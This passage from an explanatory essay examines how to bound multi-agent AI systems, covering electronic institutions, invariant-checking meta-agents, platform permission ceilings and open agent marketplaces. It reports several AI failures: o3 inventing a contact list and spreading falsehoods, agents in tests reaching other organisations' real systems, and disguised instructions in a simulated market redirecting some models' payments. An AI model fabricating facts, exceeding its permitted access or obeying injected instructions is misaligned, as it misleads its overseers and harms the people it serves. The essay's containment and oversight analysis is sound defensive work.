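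One documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each agent spent more than eight hours on it before a person ended the search.

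This is a single incident with models that are now more than a year old, and the experiment gave them unusual freedom. Still, it shows how a shared record can preserve an error after someone has corrected it in conversation. It also weakens the case for mixing models from different companies, because this group already did so.

Many of the controls that Reid and colleagues recommend concern the handoff between agents. In their example, a contractor asks an assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes the request on as a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the assistant had to fill in a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, so the booking agent would ask. A form can't catch every error, though. A mistaken figure of 105,000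 units would still fit in a quantity field, so a manufacturer would also need a check against last year's orders, or one that compares the final result with the original task.

When something goes wrong, it may be impossible to blame one agent. Reid and colleagues call it diffuse causation when harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. The lamp shortage is a fair example. They suggest assigning responsibility to named people in advance, so it doesn't depend on finding the decisive step afterwards. At the shop, one person would have to be responsible for how the three agents work together, in addition to anyone who looks after a single agent.

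### Electronic institutions

Researchers were designing rules for groups of software agents long before anyone built agents on language models. In the late 1990s, Carles Sierra and Pablo Noriega began work on electronic institutions at an AI research institute near Barcelona. *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2001) covers how to specify one precisely. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) presents a later model that is detailed enough for engineers to build from.

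The idea comes from human institutions such as auction houses. An auction house has no control over what buyers think or want, but it decides who may bid, when, and what counts as a bid. An electronic institution does the same for programs. It has four main parts:

- a shared vocabulary, so that "lot" or "bid" means the same to every agent
- scenes, which are meetings with a fixed protocol that sets out who may send which message at which point
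- links between scenes, which determine where an agent can go next
- software that checks each message and lets only valid ones take effect

In AMELI, the platform the Barcelona group used to run its institutions, a program called a governor sits between each agent and the institution and does this checking. The protocol refers to roles, such as buyer or auctioneer, rather than particular agents, so one agent can replace another without any change to the rules.

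In this kind of institution, agents can act on one another only by sending messages. D'Inverno and colleagues compare this to correspondence chess, where a player makes a move by posting it, without touching a shared board. AlphaGo can output only legal moves, and the institution restricts a whole group of agents in a similar way.

Their main example is a Spanish fish market. Sellers deliver their fish, buyers register, the auction takes place and the buyers pay. Each of these steps is a scene. The table follows one lot through an auction with rising bids, using invented names and amounts.

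| Attempted message | Result |
|---|---|
| Marta's agent bids 100 euros before it has registered | Rejected, because an agent can reach the auction only from the registration scene |
| Jon's agent bids 120 euros | Admitted |
| Marta's agent, now registered with 500 euros of credit, bids 110 euros | Rejected, because each bid has to exceed the last |
| Marta's agent bids 130 euros | Admitted |
| Jon's agent reports that the ice under the fish has melted | Rejected, because the auction protocol has no such message |
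| The auctioneer declares the lot sold to Marta's agent | Admitted; Marta's credit falls to 370 euros and the payment begins |

The protocol reduces the number of joint situations to examine. The agents may have thousands of internal states, but the auction depends only on a few facts, such as the highest bid, the bidder and each buyer's credit. Agents in different scenes don't interact directly. Designers can then check the dialogues that the protocol permits for problems. *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) presents a method for automating part of this work by checking whether an institution's norms are consistent with one another and with the dialogues. Such a check could find, for example, a rule that obliges winners to pay in an institution where no link leads from the auction to the payment scene.

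Messages that are each valid can together produce an invalid result. The market can hold several auctions at once, and it lowers a buyer's credit only after a sale. Suppose Marta's agent, with 370 euros left, bids 200 euros in each of two auctions. Each bid is within its credit, but if it wins both lots, it owes 400 euros. This is the same as Sterling's budget problem. The market can prevent it by reserving the money when an agent bids, if its designers anticipate simultaneous auctions.

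The drawback of this design is that agents can't send any message its designers didn't include. Jon's agent had information that every bidder would have wanted, and the governor rejected it. The market's records would show an orderly sale even though the fish was spoiled, much as the shop's web form would record a dead customer's parcel as "changed my mind". To handle unforeseen cases without letting the agents discuss them freely, the designers could add an "objection" message that suspends the auction and calls a member of staff.

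Language models have revived interest in such structures. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, draws on this research to argue that agents coordinate effectively only under explicit institutions that don't depend on how each agent works inside. Language models make protocols easier to adopt, since they can follow one from a written description. But they also make the boundary harder to keep, because if a message form includes a free-text field, an agent can put anything in it, and the vocabulary no longer limits what passes between agents.

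### Preventing violations or punishing them

When the governor rejects a bid that is too low, it makes the violation impossible. Researchers call this regimentation. Enforcement instead leaves the violation possible and responds to it afterwards. For example, the market can't make a buyer collect his fish by noon, but it can fine him or exclude him from the next auction.

Regimentation works only if the software can recognise a violation before it takes effect. A program can easily compare two bids, but it cannot tell from a seller's message whether the fish is fresh. Enforcement allows more time to gather evidence, since somebody can inspect the fish later. It also lets an agent break a rule for a good reason and leaves a person to judge the reason. But it allows some harm to happen first, and it requires someone to notice the violation, identify the agent responsible and impose a penalty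 that affects its behaviour.

The last requirement is a problem for software agents. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities are temporary. The organisers of the AI Village eventually banned o3, after it had spread false information for months. Such a ban works by removing the agent, so it protects the others only from then on. Fines make even less sense inside a single company, because the shop would be fining itself. The remaining options are to correct the agent, withdraw its access, or hold its human owner to account.

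When one organisation runs all the agents, regimentation is therefore usually the better choice for rules that software can check. Hsu and colleagues apply it to the platforms on which banks build agents, arguing that actions outside the permitted classes should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". The claim in the platform's Profile covers every agent on the platform, so one counterexample would disprove it. A policy that agents could ignore would therefore offer little assurance.

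A mistaken rule does more harm under regimentation, however, because nobody can get around it. If the fish market's designers had mistakenly set the minimum increase between bids at 100 euros instead of 10, the software would reject sensible bids until a person corrected the rule, whereas buyers at a human auction would ignore the mistake and carry on.

### Designs without messages between agents

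Sterling goes further and doesn't let agents communicate with each other directly. The design, called Agentic Redux, gives each agent only the part of the system's data that it needs. To change that data, an agent must send a proposal to a central "meta-agent", which sees all the data and checks the proposal against a list of invariants, meaning conditions that must always hold. If the proposal would break one, the meta-agent refuses it and logs the reason. Otherwise it makes the change and sends each agent its updated part.

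In the budget example, the agents can propose both payments. The meta-agent approves whichever it considers first and refuses the other, because the total would exceed $100,000. The $100,000 limit covers every combination of amounts, so nobody has to list them. This is how the design handles the 8,000 states.

Sterling also gives a procedure for finding the invariants that need a central check. For each invariant, a developer lists the data it refers to. An agent that holds all of those data can check the invariant by itself, but if the data belong to two or more agents, the meta-agent has to check it.

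The example that led to the design concerns drug tests under Arizona's public health programme, which limits how many laboratory tests it pays for according to how long a patient has been abstinent. A patient who has gone at least 90 days without a positive test may have three laboratory tests in 90 days. A patient within 30 days of a positive test may have only one every seven days. David, in the first group, has a negative laboratory test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and his clinic orders a laboratory test to confirm the result. A billing agent that still has David's old status would approve the second laboratory test. But the screening result has moved him to the second group, so the programme won't pay for another laboratory test within seven days of the first. Deciding this correctly requires the billing and clinical records together.

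Sterling uses the typed lambda calculus, a formal model of programming, to prove that a system that starts in a valid state can't reach one that violates an invariant, whatever the agents propose. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the language model is, and it holds even if the agents produce nonsense or an attacker controls them. Sterling still recommends adding a separate monitoring layer, since real software has bugs that a proof doesn't cover.

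The proof applies to the invariants as written. If one of them misstates the policy, the meta-agent will enforce the mistake. Sterling therefore allows for a human "counselor" who may approve changes that violate an invariant. In the drug-testing system, the counselor decides how to respond to a relapse. Sterling also maintains that the guarantee still holds with a counselor, but this can be true only if the guarantee excludes the counselor's own decisions.

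The proof also shows only that bad outcomes are prevented, not that the work gets done, which Sterling leaves to a later paper. A meta-agent that refused everything would never overspend, but it would get nothing done. Every change has to pass through one program, which could become a bottleneck, although checking a list of conditions is usually much faster than generating a proposal with the language model.

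Agents that can't talk also can't help each other. If the clinical agent notices that a laboratory has mixed up two patients' samples, it can only propose changes to its own data. The design also leaves some ways for agents to influence each other. One agent's approved change can affect which of another's proposals the meta-agent accepts. If developers let two agents see the same free-text notes, one could in effect write to the other. Sterling's second system, for disclosing security flaws, avoids this by giving each agent separate data.

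A simpler way to prevent write skew is to let only one agent work at a time. Customer-facing systems already tend to do this, according to Reid and colleagues. A routing agent passes the customer's whole request to a specialist and then stops, so little can get lost in the handoff. The company gives up the speed of parallel work and any back-and-forth between the agents.

Taking turns would not have helped, because the three agents already acted one after another. A shared vocabulary with different terms for a returned lamp and a price adjustment would have kept the delivery from being cancelled. Sterling's meta-agent could have stopped the price cut if the shop had limited the refunds that a single cut could trigger. Without such a limit, it would have approved the cut, all 400 refunds and the cancellation, and logged each as valid.

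## Can an open agent ecosystem be bounded?

Suppose the online shop, which built all three of its agents itself, now lets staff build more for their own work and lets suppliers connect agents that negotiate deliveries. The shop can't know which agents will be running next week or what people will ask of them, so it can no longer list the situations the agents will meet.

### Who admits agents, tools and tasks

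In an open agent ecosystem, many owners can add agents and tools without a central party approving each one. How open a system is depends on who may add agents, add tools and set tasks, and some of these permissions can be stricter than others. The shop chose its refund agent and the agent's tools, but any customer can set the agent a task by sending a message.

Company platforms are one step more open than a closed system. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the US bank BNY are building agents on its Eliza platform. At the payments company Stripe, one agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams keep creating and changing their own agents. Each platform has a single owner, which puts both in the most tightly governed of the three tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish. The other two are environments shared under agreed rules and open environments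 that no authority covers. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, uses nearly the same tiers. But nobody at BNY could write down in advance what 20,000 people's agents will do, so a system with one owner can still be open in the tasks it takes on.

Tool registries, the catalogues from which agents obtain tools, range from curated to almost unrestricted. For example, Anthropic continues to review the remote tools in its directory, but anyone can publish a tool on a public code-sharing site. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute, all released between November 2024 and February 2026 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools.

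Marketplaces can have entry rules. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. According to Reid and colleagues, the merchant and the banks on both sides can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study what happens when both buyers and sellers use agents. They ran it with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. An agent has to register and can then take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay and receive messages. As in an electronic institution, the market fixes the form of each action, but a text message can contain anything.

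Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, requires much less of its members. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), an agent registers with an API key, a code that identifies a program, and doesn't have to name a human operator. In February, the site's home page showed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind a reported 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

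| Setting | Who admits agents | Who admits tools | Who sets tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's first three agents | The shop | The shop | The shop, and customers through their messages |
| A company platform such as Stripe's | Teams within the company | The company | Any employee |
| A curated tool registry | Each agent's owner | The registry's reviewers | Each agent's user |
| Microsoft's simulated market | The market, through registration | The market, which offers five actions | Customers |
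| A public tool registry | Each agent's owner | Anyone who publishes a tool | Each agent's user |
| Moltbook | Anyone whose agent has a key | Each agent's owner | Owners, and in effect other agents through their posts |

### A ceiling instead of a list

Hsu and colleagues propose a format for banks called the Agent Reliability Profile, which normally contains the claim that one agent works reliably in a described domain. They don't think a whole platform can have such a Profile, because its domain is "open by construction". Each session gets its tools when it starts, and the agents keep changing. Profiles for individual agents would add little on their own, since employees can create and alter agents very quickly and the platform's settings determine which actions are available to an agent.

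Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a Platform Baseline Profile, in which the owner claims only a ceiling. One can write the claim as three conditions that hold for every session *x* on the platform:

autonomy(*x*) ≤ *T*ₘₐₓ, actions(*x*) ⊆ *A*ₘₐₓ, data(*x*) ⊆ authorised(*x*).

No session may work with more autonomy than the stated tier unless it passes a stated gate. No session can use a class of action outside the stated set or reach data outside its own authorised context. These conditions don't refer to particular situations, so the claim also applies to unforeseen tasks.

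Suppose the shop limits what agents built by its staff can do. These agents may only read order records, draft text and write internal notes, and a person has to approve every note. One of the shop's buyers then builds an agent that looks for customers who return a lot of clothes. The shop didn't anticipate this task, but it knows that the agent can't cancel orders or read the payroll.

For a platform to qualify, Hsu and colleagues require:

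- a maximum autonomy tier that software enforces, with a defined gate for exceptions
- a closed registry of skills and tools, with version numbers and admission standards
- a permanent record of the limits that applied in each session
- technical separation of data that belong to different contexts
- version control over the platform's components
- a map of how components depend on one another, so that an update voids only the Profiles it affects

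The second requirement makes the platform only partly open. Staff may combine tools in ways nobody has listed, but somebody has admitted each tool. The proposal would therefore not work for an agent that fetches its own tools from a public registry.

Testing can't prove such a claim, because the claim has to hold in every session. If testers run 3,000 randomly chosen sessions without finding a breach, they can be about 95% confident that the true breach rate is below 0.1%. But if 20,000 employees each start ten sessions a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still allow nearly 200 breaches a day. This is probably why Hsu and colleagues base the assurance on how engineers build the platform's control software, and use hostile tests mainly to look for counterexamples.

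A Platform Baseline Profile also covers only containment. The buyer's agent might wrongly mark a customer as a serial returner because she bought three sizes of one coat, and staff might then treat her coldly. No rule covers this case, and it falls below the ceiling. The agent therefore still needs its own Profile, which refers to the platform's and adds a claim about this particular job.

### How permeable the boundary is

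A platform has an owner who can set limits, but a network of markets usually has none. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what a boundary could mean in such a network. It uses "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, a broader sense of "sandbox" than an isolated place to run code. People may design such an economy deliberately, or it may emerge as they adopt agents. Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable economy unless people change course. In the extreme case, agents would take part in the ordinary human economy.

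Giving agents their own currency can make the boundary less permeable. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for some of the agents' currency, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its user. If the currency collapses, users lose credits but their bank balances stay intact, provided that somebody limits the exchange of credits for money. For example, if the limit were 50 euros per user per day and there were 10,000 users, at most 500,000 euros could cross the boundary daily, whatever caused the collapse.

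Tomašev and colleagues accept that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. How well a sandbox insulates the wider economy also depends on how much economic activity goes through the agents' markets. If agents book half of all holiday flats, a failure in their markets will affect travellers who have never used an agent, even if exchange with the wider economy is strictly limited.

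The paper calls permeability a controllable design variable, but also a collective property that no single actor controls, so controlling it requires the participants to act together. If one bank refuses to exchange agents' credits and another accepts them, the credits will flow through the second bank. Reid and colleagues find the same obstacle at a more basic level. Technical standards for identifying agents exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities, and nobody can compel owners to use them. Many owners in an open network can therefore each limit their own agents, yet nobody can truthfully make a claim about every session.

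### Permitted content and permitted combinations

A leak is a situation or effect outside the declared domain that gets past an active boundary. Open systems have at least four sources of leaks. The first is content that the boundary allows. Most checks apply to the resource and not to what passes through it, so an approved channel can deliver almost any text.

Bansal and colleagues let some businesses in their simulated market write dishonest descriptions of themselves, with false credentials, invented reviews, warnings about competitors and text disguised as system instructions. Customer agents have to read descriptions to choose a restaurant, so the market's rules allowed all of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable to several tactics, and false instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

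Honest content can also lead an agent to choose badly. In another test, the customer agents received valid proposals one after another. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which gave the quickest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from offering better food, and the customer agent's owner would see only a completed order.

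Content from Moltbook may also reach other domains, because the agents there have jobs elsewhere, for example as coding agents or personal assistants. The same assistant may read strangers' posts in the morning and answer its owner's email in the afternoon, even if the owner thinks of these as separate activities.

Permitted actions can also combine into one that nobody permitted, as when three agents together pay a forged invoice. A platform with 1,000 tools has 499,500 possible pairs, too many to review individually. When some tools are general-purpose, the list of tools is a poor guide even to the single actions an agent can take. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's files in Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. A company that removes only the dedicated tool may leave the other two routes open.

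The World Economic Forum offers a partial remedy. If agent *A* calls agent *B*, then *B* may do only what both have permission to do:

permissions(*B*, when called by *A*) = permissions(*A*) ∩ permissions(*B*).

Suppose one of the shop's agents may read supplier contracts and another may send messages to suppliers. If the first calls the second, the intersection of their permissions is empty, so no contract terms can leave the shop this way. But the rule would also stop the agents from sending a supplier a harmless reminder about its own contract. And it doesn't apply if the first agent saves a summary in a shared folder and the second finds it there the next day, because neither agent has called the other.

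Most evidence about combinations of agents comes from simpler programs. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to interactions between automated trading programs. For agents built on language models, the sources contain experiments and plausible arguments, but no comparable event in a real market.

### Tools, models and counterparties that change

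The third kind of leak develops while the written boundary stays the same. Stein estimates that tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending payments, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rest were for reading or analysing data. Most of the shift came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The estimate relies on download counts for 3,854 MCP servers, the programs that provide tools, and downloads don't show whether an agent used the tools. Still, an auditor who assumed in 2024 that agents mostly read or analysed data would have been wrong by February 2026.

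AI systems now also help write the tools. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People may have reviewed this code carefully, but tools can now be written faster than anyone can review them.

Some systems pass such changes on automatically. In Microsoft's simulated market, agents look up which actions are available, so if the operators add refunds or reviews, every agent can find and use the new action without an update. This is convenient, but it has the same effect as adding delivery robots to the taxonomy behind a permissive ODD. An agent tested on five actions may gain a sixth that its business has never tested. A model update can also change an agent without notice, which is one reason Profiles expire.

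The other participants change too. The shop tested its refund agent with messages from people, but customers increasingly have their own agents, which may use the same web form. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later it may face dozens of them, competing for the same few slots with strategies that have adapted to one another. In driving terms, the agent's ODD is the same but its target operational domain has changed, partly because companies deployed such agents. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the tests regularly and comparing an agent with its own past behaviour, since any outside benchmark will become outdated.

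### Owners and users who widen the scope

People also widen the domain on purpose. Claude Code users do this in a small way when they choose "don't ask again". The World Economic Forum describes employees who build an agent for their own work, which colleagues then copy because it is useful. Its playbook calls for formal authorisation once such an agent connects to company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions, but a popular spreadsheet helper may reach that point without anyone noticing.

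Users don't always wait for an official tool. According to Stein, somebody published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools in April and August 2025. Consumers face even fewer obstacles because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they can approve an agent without asking a risk or compliance department.

Moltbook shows how hard it can be to tell an agent that strays from one whose owner sends it somewhere. The site became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded religions or denounced humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) sorted agents by the timing of their activity. A security breach took the site offline on 31 January, and agents had to log in again afterwards. The researchers could then check their classification against which agents needed a human operator to log in. The dramatic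 posts came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the site's social network, holds, however, that public traces alone can't settle how much of the activity humans prompted. The outage provides somewhat better evidence than ordinary traces, but it is still indirect.

Robotaxi companies typically widen a domain in stages. To add motorways, for example, a company drives them first with a trained person at the wheel, then driverless but without paying passengers, and only then opens them to the public. The change applies to the whole fleet, and the company can reverse it, as Waymo did when it tightened its weather limits after a car drove into a flood. A passenger can't add motorways to the ODD. With a software agent, the person who wants the extra scope can often grant it in seconds, and the testing comes later, if at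 all.

The World Economic Forum's "promotion gates" come closest to the driving practice. An organisation decides in advance what evidence an agent needs before it gets more authority, and named people approve each step. The agent starts with tasks in which mistakes are minor and reversible. The shop might raise its refund limit from 100 to 200 dollars once reviewers have checked 1,000 refunds and found no more than five wrong. Gates like this depend on attentive reviewers, so Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting proposals that are harmless but clearly wrong, and measuring how many the reviewers catch. These gates don't constrain a consumer who installs an agent at home.

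### Keeping agents in closed domains

One response to these leaks is to keep agents out of open systems. Reid and colleagues treat this as a legitimate choice for companies that serve the public, and their interviews suggest that most such companies currently make it. For example, Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, uses an agent called Buddy to help customers choose from its catalogue. A narrow agent like this is less flexible, but its owner can test most of what it will be asked.

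The simulated market provides some evidence that a smaller domain also helps the agent. Bansal and colleagues measured consumer welfare as the sum of each customer's gain, which is the value of getting the whole order right minus the price paid. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when given the three best-matching businesses.

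But the researchers could pick the three best matches only because they had generated the customers and businesses themselves. A real shop would have to know its market very well to make such a list, and the list would exclude a better supplier that appeared the following week. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may cope better with a hundred options.

A closed domain is also hard to keep closed. The refund agent has to read what customers send, including messages from customers' own agents. If the shop's agents are too limited, staff may install something else, as people did with the unofficial calendar tool. The evidence supports using closed domains for recurring tasks where a mechanical check, such as a login, controls what gets in.

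### Bounding only the effects

The Platform Baseline Profile follows the opposite approach, which is to let agents meet anything and limit only what they can do. The main advantage is that these limits go out of date more slowly than a list of situations. If the shop gives an agent a budget of 100 euros and every payment has to go through it, the limit also holds for a tool published tomorrow. The rapid change in Stein's data is probably the best evidence for this approach.

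Reid and colleagues recommend similar measures for companies whose agents work on the open internet. A company can cap its exposure to each unknown counterparty and add circuit breakers, which stop an agent that exceeds a set limit on its rate of actions, number of tool calls or total resource use. Financial markets use circuit breakers to halt trading during a crash. Choosing the thresholds is difficult, because a low one interrupts legitimate work on a busy day and a high one stops the agent too late.

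Small limits on individual agents can also add up to a large total. If 20,000 agents may each spend 100 euros a day, together they can spend 2 million euros, and a fault in the model they share could make them all do it on the same day. A platform owner can set a joint limit, but nobody can do so on an open network. Reid and colleagues note that several operators would have to act together to halt a failure that spreads through shared registries and marketplaces. No standards body has brought them together for this, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator who interrupted everyone's business.

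A spending limit does not prevent bad advice, such as a wrong answer to the man with the scorched wall. It also does not catch poor choices below the limit, such as thousands of customers' agents each accepting the first offer they receive.

The limits also have to work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in tests had acted on other organisations' real systems. Even companies with a great deal of expertise, then, can be wrong about what their agents can reach. Those agents had unusual freedom and skills, so the cases don't show how often an office assistant would do the same.

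### Relying on the agent's judgement

Some situations will get past any list and stay below any limit, leaving only the agent's own judgement. Supporters of relying on that judgement can point out that people manage this way. A buyer on her first trip to a foreign trade fair has a budget and a few instructions, and otherwise uses her common sense. An agent that recognises a false warning about a competitor protects its owner in every market, including new ones, and nobody has to foresee the wording of the lie.

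The tests of dishonest descriptions support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted tactics that redirected all of some other models' payments, and since the market's rules were the same for every model, the difference came from the models. Agents may also be able to learn local rules as they go. *MoltNet* (2026) studied 148,000 Moltbook agents over about a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them.

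The Moltbook agents also enforced norms outside the communities where those norms arose. An agent that applies one forum's customs in another has in effect failed to notice that it left its ODD. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, but their behavior only weakly matched the personas they declared, which should worry an owner who relies on a written description of the agent's character. People evidently prompted many Moltbook posts, so some of these norms may come partly from people.

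An agent with good judgement in one respect may lack it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost never misled by dishonest descriptions, but in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time. An owner who had tested only its resistance to manipulation would have trusted it too much. Owners also choose the model for their own agent but not for the agents it deals with. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive, hostile agent reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

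The shop could combine the three approaches for its supplier agents by admitting only suppliers it already knows, limiting each order to 2,000 euros, and letting its own agent negotiate within those limits. Suppose a known supplier's agent then reports that 80 table lamps are delayed and offers another model at the same price, for a total of 1,600 euros. The order meets both conditions, but the replacement lamps have foreign plugs, and the shop has no rule about plugs because its usual lamps have always had the right ones. The shop will avoid a delivery of unusable lamps only if its agent asks about the plugs or a staff member reads the order before it goes out.
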